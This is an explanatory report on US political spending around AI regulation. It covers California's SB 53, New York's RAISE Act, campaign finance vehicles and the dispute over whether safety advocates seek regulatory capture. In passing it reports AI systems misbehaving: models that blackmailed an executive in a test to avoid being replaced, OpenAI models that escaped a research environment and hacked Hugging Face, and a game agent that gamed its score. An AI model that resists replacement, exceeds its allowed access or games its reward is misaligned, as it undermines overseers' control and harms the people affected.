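# Political Spending on AI Policy and the Backlash Against AI Safety Advocates

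## AI safety advocates and the American system of political money

AI safety advocates are people and groups who call for rules or research to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes human control. Much of their recent work in the United States concerns a few state laws and federal attempts to override them. AI companies, their executives and their investors have a direct interest in the same laws, and in August 2025 some of those executives and investors began to pool large sums for election campaigns. The advocates have since faced public accusations, subpoenas and hostile advertising, and some have responded with campaign money of their own.

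### Who the advocates are

Some advocates work at research nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help. Others work at policy groups that draft bills and lobby for them, such as Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 while still at school, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group led by the former congressman Brad Carson. Protest groups such as PauseAI want to halt development of the most powerful systems. Some advocates also work at AI companies. Jan Leike, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as their developers intend, has given his own money to political committees that favour stronger safeguards.

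AI safety advocates often have allies with other concerns on particular bills. When California's legislature considered SB 53, its law on the largest AI models, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed three sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Labour and civil society groups also supported the bill. The AI industry was split from the start. Anthropic, which would have to obey the law, supported it, while two business associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three others opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

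Many advocates came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how their money and careers can do the most good. During the 2010s, many of them concluded that advanced AI might endanger all of humanity and that very few people were working on the problem, so an extra dollar or researcher would make a large difference. Donors close to the movement, especially the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funded research institutes, fellowships and policy groups. Some of the people they supported later joined AI companies. The connection still shows in campaign filings. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that most of the named donors to one set of safety-linked committees had ties to effective altruism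 and the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community. Not every advocate belongs to the movement, and the unions behind SB 53 plainly had their own reasons for supporting it.

### What the two state laws require

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counts one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Two later laws are central to the present dispute because they deal with catastrophic harm from the largest models.

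Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

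Large developers have the heavier duties. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. With every new model, it must publish a summary of those tests and say how much outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must leave employees free to report serious dangers to the authorities.

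The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases, and a large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The act does not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

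New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley sets out this sequence in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, but the amendments replaced that threshold with SB 53's revenue test of $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

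The remaining provisions of New York's RAISE Act are close to California's SB 53, with a few stricter terms. Developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the large developers, and the attorney general can sue those that fail to report or make false statements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that private citizens cannot sue under the act. The department also has broad power to make further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

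A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. Fines that small can hardly explain the sums both sides have raised. The larger question is arguably which government will write the next rules and how strict they will be.

Preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject, could remove state safety requirements for AI developers. Under New York's RAISE Act, for example, a large developer that found in 2027 that one of its models had caused a safety incident would have 72 hours to tell the state. If Congress had by then barred states from regulating frontier models without creating a federal duty to report, the company could lawfully tell no government at all. Supporters of preemption want a single national standard instead of rules that differ from state to state. Most safety advocates object to overriding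 state law before a federal standard of similar strength exists. SB 53, a state law, similarly overrides city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted from 2025 onwards.

Congress has already rejected a Trump administration proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 intended to take AI regulation away from the states, and that Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

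### Four vehicles for political money

Anyone who wants to change the membership of Congress, and so the odds of preemption, has to work within federal campaign finance law, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers. The type of organization the money goes through determines what a donor may do and what the public finds out.

A company that holds or is negotiating a federal contract may not contribute to federal candidates, parties or political committees, or pay for federal election ads itself. The ban begins when negotiations open or the government asks for proposals, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work or the negotiations end, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024). It covers many AI companies because they increasingly sell to the government. Their executives and employees may still spend their own money, and the ban does not apply to state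 and local elections.

Contributions to a candidate's own campaign face the tightest limits. The FEC's *Contribution limits* states that an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election for the 2025–2026 elections, or $7,000 if the candidate ran in both a primary and a general election. Companies may not contribute to the campaign. These contributions are called hard money, and the campaign must report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200. To protect the cap, the coordination rule treats an outsider's spending on an ad planned with the campaign as a contribution. On 30 June 2026, however, the Supreme Court held in *NRSC v. FEC* that political parties may spend unlimited sums in coordination with their own candidates. The decision did not change the limits on individuals and corporate PACs, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican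 Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

A corporate PAC (political action committee) lets a company's people give together under the company's name. The company may pay the running costs, but the money for candidates must come from individuals, who can each give the PAC up to $5,000 a year. The PAC may solicit only a restricted class, chiefly executives, shareholders and their families, and the company may not reimburse them, including through bonuses, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) page *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF* (SSF, or "separate segregated fund", is the legal term for such a PAC). An established PAC may give a candidate $5,000 per election, and any ad it plans with the candidate counts toward that limit. It must report its donors and contributions to the FEC. Federal contractors may also run a PAC, since no company money reaches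 a candidate; Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* describes this as the lawful path for them.

Super PACs came out of two court rulings in early 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that companies may spend as much as they like on independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with a campaign. The Court reasoned that such spending does not corrupt, or appear to corrupt, the politician who benefits. It upheld the disclosure rules and, according to the FEC's summary, left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place. Two months later, a federal appeals court extended this reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. It held that because independent spending cannot corrupt, gifts to groups that only make independent expenditures cannot corrupt either, so the government has no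 grounds to cap them. According to the FEC, the court also upheld the requirement that these groups register and name their donors.

A super PAC may therefore accept any amount from a person, a company or a union. It may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, and federal contractors may not fund it. The ban on contractor funding does not always stop contractors from giving through related entities. Transformer reported that Perplexity, an AI search company and government contractor, gave $100,000 to the industry-linked network Leading the Future through a legally separate entity, Perplex AI.

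Campaign finance law defines "coordinate" more narrowly than everyday usage does. Under the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, an ad is coordinated only if it meets three conditions. Somebody other than the campaign must pay for it. Its content must relate to the election, e.g., by urging a vote for a candidate, or by naming a House or Senate candidate in that candidate's own district or state within 90 days of the vote. There must also have been relevant contact, such as a request from the candidate, a substantial discussion of campaign plans, or a shared consultant who passes on inside information. Using information from a candidate's public website generally does not count as contact. A super PAC may also ask candidates where they stand on AI legislation, as long as they don't discuss the campaign's plans or needs.

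The 501(c)(4) group is named after a section of the tax code. Ordinary charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3), may not do campaign work and may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) group may lobby without limit and do some campaign work, as long as campaign work is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). Lawyers have usually read "primary" to mean half of the group's spending or more, though a cautious group may stay well below that. The IRS may tax the group's political spending. Donors may give unlimited amounts, and the group does not have to name them publicly. If the group coordinates an ad with a candidate, the ad becomes a contribution, as it would for a super PAC.

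A federal contractor may give to a 501(c)(4) group only for purposes other than federal elections. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the main safety-linked network, came with that restriction. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the contractor rules, as the site reported in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*.

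### One million dollars in each vehicle

The donor in each row of the table has $1 million and wants a particular candidate to win a seat in the House of Representatives. The donor is a company in the second row and an individual in all the others.

| Vehicle | What the $1 million may buy | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate campaign | $7,000 of support across the primary and general election. It would take 143 people giving the maximum to put $1 million in the candidate's hands. | The donor's name, employer and amount |
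| Corporate PAC | Only the PAC's running costs. If 200 executives and shareholders gave $5,000 each, the PAC could give $10,000 to each of 100 candidates over the two elections. | The names of the 200 people and of every candidate who took the money |
| Super PAC | $1 million of ads for the candidate or against a rival | The donor's name and amount in the next regular filing; the cost and target of the ads within 24 or 48 hours |
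| 501(c)(4) group with no other funds | Just under $500,000 of the same ads, with the rest going to polling, lobbying and ads about issues | The cost and target of the election ads, but usually not the donor |

Hard money is scarce because the law caps how much each person can give, so a rich supporter who wants to raise more has to find other donors. Super PACs have no such cap but must disclose their donors' names, although gifts from the last weeks of a campaign are disclosed only after the vote.

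A donor can get most of the benefits of a super PAC without the publicity by giving through a 501(c)(4) group. The group passes the money to the super PAC, whose filing lists the group as the source. This is the usual route for dark money. A donor who gives the group $1 million can have more than $500,000 of it go to the super PAC, because the half-of-spending rule applies to the group's whole budget and not to each gift. If a second donor gives the group slightly more than $1 million for public education only, the first donor's entire $1 million can go to the super PAC and still be less than half of the group's spending.

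### "Vote for" and "call your congressman"

The rules for much of the spending on AI policy depend on the wording of advertisements. An ad that says "vote for Smith" or "defeat Jones" is express advocacy, and a group that pays for one without coordinating with a candidate or party makes an independent expenditure. The group must identify itself in the ad and report the cost to the FEC. If it is a 501(c)(4), the cost also counts towards the share of its spending that is political. It may not use money from federal contractors to pay for the ad.

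Public First Action ran an ad in New Jersey that said the state needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." The ad might well make viewers more inclined to vote for Gottheimer, but because it does not directly tell anyone how to vote, it does not necessarily count as political activity for tax purposes, Transformer explained. A group may therefore be able to pay for it with money it could never spend on an ad telling people to vote for him.

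Even an ad that avoids explicitly urging a vote for or against a candidate still counts as express advocacy under FEC rules if a reasonable person could read it only as an appeal to elect or defeat someone, whatever its makers intended. A separate rule covers broadcast, cable and satellite ads that name a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Anyone who spends more than $10,000 a year on these ads must file a report that identifies certain contributors. The rule does not cover the same ad on a website.

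For part of the 2026 campaign, the FEC could not enforce any of these rules. The commission needs four members to hold hearings, make rules or bring enforcement cases, and by October it had two, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026). The law still applied. The Justice Department could still prosecute crimes, and a restored commission may take up old violations, the Congressional Research Service notes. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Senate Rules Committee has since voted along party lines to advance two nominees. If the full Senate confirms both and the sitting members stay, the commission will have four members.

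### Timeline, August 2025 to December 2026

- August 2025: AI investors and executives launch Leading the Future.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI rules.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- Early 2026: Anthropic gives $20 million to Public First Action.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amendments that narrow the RAISE Act.
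- 30 June 2026: The Supreme Court decides *NRSC v. FEC*.
- October 2026: The FEC is down to two members, weeks before the vote.
- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections.
- 1 December 2026: The Senate Rules Committee advances two FEC nominees.

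## The charge that safety advocates seek to capture regulation

A speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, began a public dispute in October 2025 over whether warnings about AI are a business strategy. Clark gave the speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at today's AI, he argued, find real creatures. Their makers, he said, grow them more than they design them and do not fully understand them. He expected the technology to advance very far and said he was "deeply afraid" of it. He also said that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was only a tool.

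Clark's policy request was modest by comparison. He urged the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, their users' mental health and misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend). He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state rules that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's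 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Anthropic's chief executive answered at greater length a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that the company preferred a national standard and had backed California's SB 53 because Congress was slow. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the law's exemption for smaller companies. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so the company would gain nothing by damaging them.

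Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 but kept advising the president through a science and technology council, and he widened the charge. In July, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open models, which anyone can download and modify. In August he said that a federal AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In September he told reporters that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", as quoted in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

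### Capture, lobbying, sincere advocacy and marketing

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries often seek regulation because they can use the state's power against competitors. An established firm may welcome an expensive licence if the expense keeps newcomers out. Stigler also noted that industries try to suppress substitutes for their products, as butter producers once did with margarine.

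Later scholars broadened the idea to include rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as captured only if its outcome goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes a good law that a company persuaded lawmakers to pass, as well as a bad law that benefits a company that had no part in it.

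Under this definition, ordinary lobbying, which gives officials technical knowledge they may lack, is not necessarily capture. Neither is sincere advocacy that also profits the advocate. A smoke alarm manufacturer may honestly believe that every home needs an alarm, even though it will profit if the law requires one. The law would be capture if, for example, the manufacturer persuaded lawmakers to require its patented design when a cheaper alarm works equally well.

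Safety warnings can also serve as marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful tells buyers that it is powerful. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took this to be the core of Sacks's charge: that talk of AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic". If so, the tactic is aimed at customers and could succeed even if every bill failed.

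Laid out in steps, the charge runs as follows:

1. Anthropic and its allies exaggerate the dangers of AI.
2. The rules they seek would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.
3. Anthropic knows this and warns of danger for that reason.
4. Lawmakers should therefore discount its warnings and proposals.

The argument does not fit some safety advocates well. METR and Encode do not sell AI models, and PauseAI wants to halt development of Anthropic's main product. An accusation about Anthropic's profits applies to these groups only if they act on the company's behalf, which would need separate proof.

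### Whether the warnings are exaggerated

Advocates' warnings vary widely in strength, and so does the evidence for them. The mildest warning is that developers cannot fully predict or control their systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer, as Kahn (2026) recounted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* The incident makes it hard to dismiss warnings about loss of control as a sales pitch, particularly since it happened at a rival of Anthropic and delayed that rival's training.

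The incident does not show that AI could kill large numbers of people or permanently escape control. Sacks's side can point to years of useful products, gradual improvement and strong competition, with none of the predicted catastrophes. Advocates answer that a safe record with weaker systems is weak evidence that stronger ones will be safe. Counting past disasters cannot settle this disagreement, and the companies hold much of the relevant evidence about their unreleased models.

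The Trump administration's conduct also weakens the claim that the fear is invented. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in 2026 the administration considered reviving government review of powerful models before release, an idea its officials had once mocked. The officials may have relied on what the companies told them, so their change of mind is not fully independent evidence.

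Anthropic chooses some of its demonstrations for effect. In one well-known exercise, its researchers placed AI models in a fictional company and found that some would blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. A member of the company's alignment team said the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Critics can fairly call this persuasion. It becomes exaggeration if the audience comes away believing that the models blackmailed people in ordinary use, or that the researchers had not built the situation to test for it.

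Clark's language has the same weakness. He wrote that he was "sure" the thing in the dark was coming to life, but he also said that AI was not yet improving itself and that his policy ideas did not depend on whether it was conscious. A listener who remembered only the creatures in the dark would be more alarmed than his full argument justifies.

### Who bears the cost of the rules

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for developers above the thresholds for computing power and revenue. The table applies SB 53 to three imaginary companies, using an illustrative cost of $10 million a year for a large developer to write a safety framework, test against it and file the reports.

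| | Start-up | Developer just above the revenue line | Leading frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 million | Slightly over $500 million | $7 billion |
| Largest training run | 10^24 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Must publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assumed yearly cost | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0 percent | About 2 percent | About 0.14 percent |

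The $7 billion figure matches Anthropic's annualized revenue when Amodei wrote his statement. Sacks's claim that Anthropic seeks rules to burden start-ups is wrong as a description of these two laws, because a young company with little revenue would escape most of the duties even if it trained a model above the computing threshold. New York's original bill would have been harder on such a company because it counted spending on computing power instead of revenue.

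Among the large developers, however, the same fixed cost is about 14 times as heavy a burden for the smallest as for the leading one. Companies that already do what the law requires have a further advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 passed. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, so that competitors must match them while the large companies spend little more. This is a more plausible way for SB 53 to help Anthropic than the one involving start-ups, though the competitors it would burden are mostly other very large companies.

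Amodei wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He added that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models need so much computing hardware. Kahn sided with him and compared AI to the restaurant industry, where large chains probably find the many safety rules easier to meet, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation can coexist with competition, but it is weaker evidence about an industry in which only a few companies can afford to train the best models.

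Revenue thresholds also fail to protect a start-up that builds on someone else's model. Sacks named two companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had developed products from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. He objected to Anthropic's stance on such models, saying that calling them tainted by intellectual property theft would scare American developers away. Open models are a cheap substitute for what Anthropic sells, so the company has a commercial interest in this dispute. Amodei replied in August that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. Whether a specific rule amounts to capture would depend on how well the risk it addresses justifies taking products off the market.

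The request for permission to slow down fits the classic theory more closely than SB 53 does. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking a process for government approval and an antitrust waiver that would let leading developers slow their work together. Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they wished and to stop asking for a law that would let them "form a cartel".

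Antitrust law usually forbids leading firms from agreeing to limit what they produce. A slowdown for safety reasons would require such an agreement, since a company that slows alone loses ground. The terms would determine whose interests the agreement served. A narrow waiver that covered only dangerous training runs, under outside supervision, would let smaller companies catch up with the leaders. If the leaders could also agree on prices, or if the approval process held back smaller companies, the leaders would be protected from competition.

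### What Anthropic believes

Clark's concern about AI safety predates Anthropic, founded in 2021. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, published an account of an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game. It drove in circles and repeatedly set its boat on fire instead of finishing the race, because that scored more points. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a global system of AI regulation. These writings make it unlikely that Clark invented his views to help Anthropic, but they do not rule out a commercial motive, since such rules might have helped OpenAI, which was itself a leading developer.

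Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, concluded, drawing on long experience of corporate spin, that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is one journalist's judgement of their character, and it doesn't answer a criticism from within the safety movement. The commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but still called the company's mission hypocritical, arguing that by building advanced AI while warning about it, Anthropic makes the work look acceptable for everybody else.

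A sincere company may also contribute to capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, notes that capture can happen without corruption. Executives may sincerely come to believe that the safest rules are the ones their own company finds easiest to follow, and regulators who know less than the company may agree. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) relies heavily on this gap in knowledge to argue that hurried safety laws can end up serving dominant technology companies. Proof that Amodei is sincere would therefore answer the accusation of fear-mongering but would not fully answer the accusation of capture.

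The marketing charge is similarly hard to prove. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. Bloomberg attributed the growth partly to demand for Anthropic's coding tools. Some customers may also have chosen the company because its warnings made it look careful or its models look powerful, but revenue figures don't show how many did.

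Sacks's allies have also made a complaint that is in tension with this charge. The investor Gavin Baker, speaking on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, blamed Amodei for the public's hostility to AI and said the hostility was making business harder for AI companies. If that is right, fear is a poor way to promote the industry, although Anthropic might still gain on its rivals. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the hostility. He blamed a "crisis of trust" and said that AI companies had yet to deliver the benefits they had promised.

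### Why a motive does not settle the risk

A lock company that warns of rising burglaries has an obvious interest in the claim, so a sensible listener will check the police figures. If burglaries have risen, the warning is true regardless of the company's motive.

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have no other evidence. If a lawmaker thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that some danger from AI is real, and Anthropic would warn of the danger whether or not it existed, the warning carries no information and the chance stays at one in ten. If Anthropic would be twice as likely to give the warning when the danger was real, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a chance of about 18 percent. Distrust of the speaker is a reason to set the warning aside and look for other evidence, but not to believe that the danger is absent.

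Distrust of Anthropic can strengthen the argument for some rules. People who doubt what the company says about its models should want independent testing and published incident reports, which would reduce the need to take its word. They also have good reason to be wary of a regulator that depends on Anthropic for all its technical advice.

### Research on how companies influence AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked them what captured AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to bring it about.

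Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three sessions touched on companies using regulation to affect competition. One expert said AI companies were not trying to build barriers against rivals because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses. Anthropic's revenue has since made that reason out of date. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. This is still a serious objection to the idea that paperwork keeps competitors out.

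Experts cited agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. These counts reflect what a small group of experts considered important in early 2024, not how often companies succeeded. The researchers also found that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which bears directly on whether Anthropic is sincere.

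In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make nearly the opposite accusation to Sacks's. They argue that companies use safety work to avoid binding rules. Their main example is testing models for dangerous abilities. They say companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, but describe the science as too young to support strict laws. More research then becomes the priority, while the companies continue to govern themselves.

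Anthropic is one of Yew and Judge's examples. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill, Amodei wrote to the state that the young science of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had used a similar argument with the federal government the year before. Yew and Judge also describe how the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought exceptions to SB 1047 for open models. Their evidence is mainly public statements and policy documents, which show how the arguments work but not how far they changed the law. They do not claim that the safety techniques fail.

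Sacks's charge conflicts with Yew and Judge's when both are applied to the same act, but a company could seek weaker rules one year and stricter ones the next. SB 53 lends some support to each charge. It turns voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties, which a company trying to avoid regulation would probably not want. It also lets each company write its own framework, which leaves much of the control with the people Yew and Judge distrust.

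There is limited evidence that technology companies commonly seek strict rules to shut out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which argues against central regulation, still describes the industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, observes that much of the industry fought SB 1047 as hard as it could, although the bill covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of models. Anthropic may be an exception, but that claim would need evidence about Anthropic itself.

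For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence and identified 27 recurring patterns. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News stories report the influence that journalists notice, so the method cannot easily show how common each pattern is.

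*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little sign that companies were overwhelming officials with technical material through comments alone, but its data do not cover private meetings. It also cites a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that applies to SB 53, that a rule matching what one group wanted does not by itself prove capture.

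### The interests of those who oppose the rules

Sacks has interests of his own. Gizmodo turned the accusation back on him, pointing out that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Investors in AI start-ups can gain from weak rules as directly as an established company can gain from strict ones. A campaign that blocked useful safety laws to protect those investments would count as capture under the broader definition. Wei and colleagues doubt that some corporate accusations of capture are sincere, and their examples include statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic's defenders have interests too. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys" in October 2025, is a partner at Greylock, which has invested in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

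Sacks, like Amodei, can reply that someone with a stake in the outcome may still be right. His main argument concerns the concentration of power. In a post that Kahn quoted, he wrote that Amodei thought the most advanced AI was too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies thought it was too powerful to leave in a few hands. A government agency that decides who may release a model would be a natural target for capture.

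Sacks also offers product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker, as an alternative to agency approval. He argues that liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. Liability applies to large and small firms alike and needs no new regulator. However, payment comes after the injury, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Liability may be enough for a defective household robot, but the threat of bankruptcy might be too weak to make a company spend enough on preventing a disaster that would kill thousands of people.

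Opponents of regulation also argue that it would hand the lead to China. Sacks warned that AI models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese companies faced no such delay. Kahn replied that some Chinese rules, including those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries which drop safety rules to win a race create a danger they all share. These arguments are about the consequences of policy, so examining anyone's investments will not settle them.

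In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but also warns against leaving Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

### Evidence that would separate capture from sincerity

Private lobbying records would be among the most useful evidence. If Anthropic praised a bill in public but privately asked lawmakers to weaken it, its warnings would deserve less trust. Amodei says the company asked for exemptions in SB 53 that helped smaller rivals. If so, early drafts and correspondence should show when it asked and whether legislators already planned to include them. Internal documents could be even more revealing. Sacks's charge would be directly supported if executives wrote that they favored a bill for the costs it would impose on competitors, or if they privately dismissed dangers they stressed in public.

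Support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity when the rule would restrict the supporter's own business. Anthropic gives up little by backing duties it already performs. It would risk much more by supporting outside inspectors who could delay its releases, or by accepting limits on its most profitable products. Another test would be whether it still supported rules after falling behind its competitors. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect its lead should then lose interest in them, while one that feared the technology should want them at least as much as before.

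The laws' effects will provide another test, but SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026. Over several years, researchers could compare what the large developers spend on compliance and see whether new companies still reach the frontier. A fall in the number of new competitors would not by itself prove capture, since the rising price of computing power could also cause it. Researchers would have to show that the law contributed to the fall, that Anthropic's influence had shaped the harmful provision, and that the public got too little safety in return.

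## The charges of hidden funding, ideology and incitement to violence

Critics direct the charge of regulatory capture mainly at Anthropic, which sells AI products. They make other accusations against advocates who have nothing to sell: that a few rich donors are posing as a movement, that the advocates follow a fringe ideology, and that their warnings drive unstable people to violence.

### A few donors behind many groups

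Politico brought the charge of hidden funding to national attention in October 2023, when it reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes and steer it towards rules that suited OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to the foundation. In December, Politico reported that the research institute RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI in the same year that it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

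The charge has since become broader and angrier. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, asking about their funding. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm helps fund Leading the Future, has dismissed efforts to tell the public about AI risk as "propaganda" backed by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

The strongest version of the accusation is about independence. If the same donors pay for the research that finds a danger, the fellows who brief Congress on it and the groups that lobby about it, a lawmaker may hear the same opinion from several sources and wrongly assume they reached it independently.

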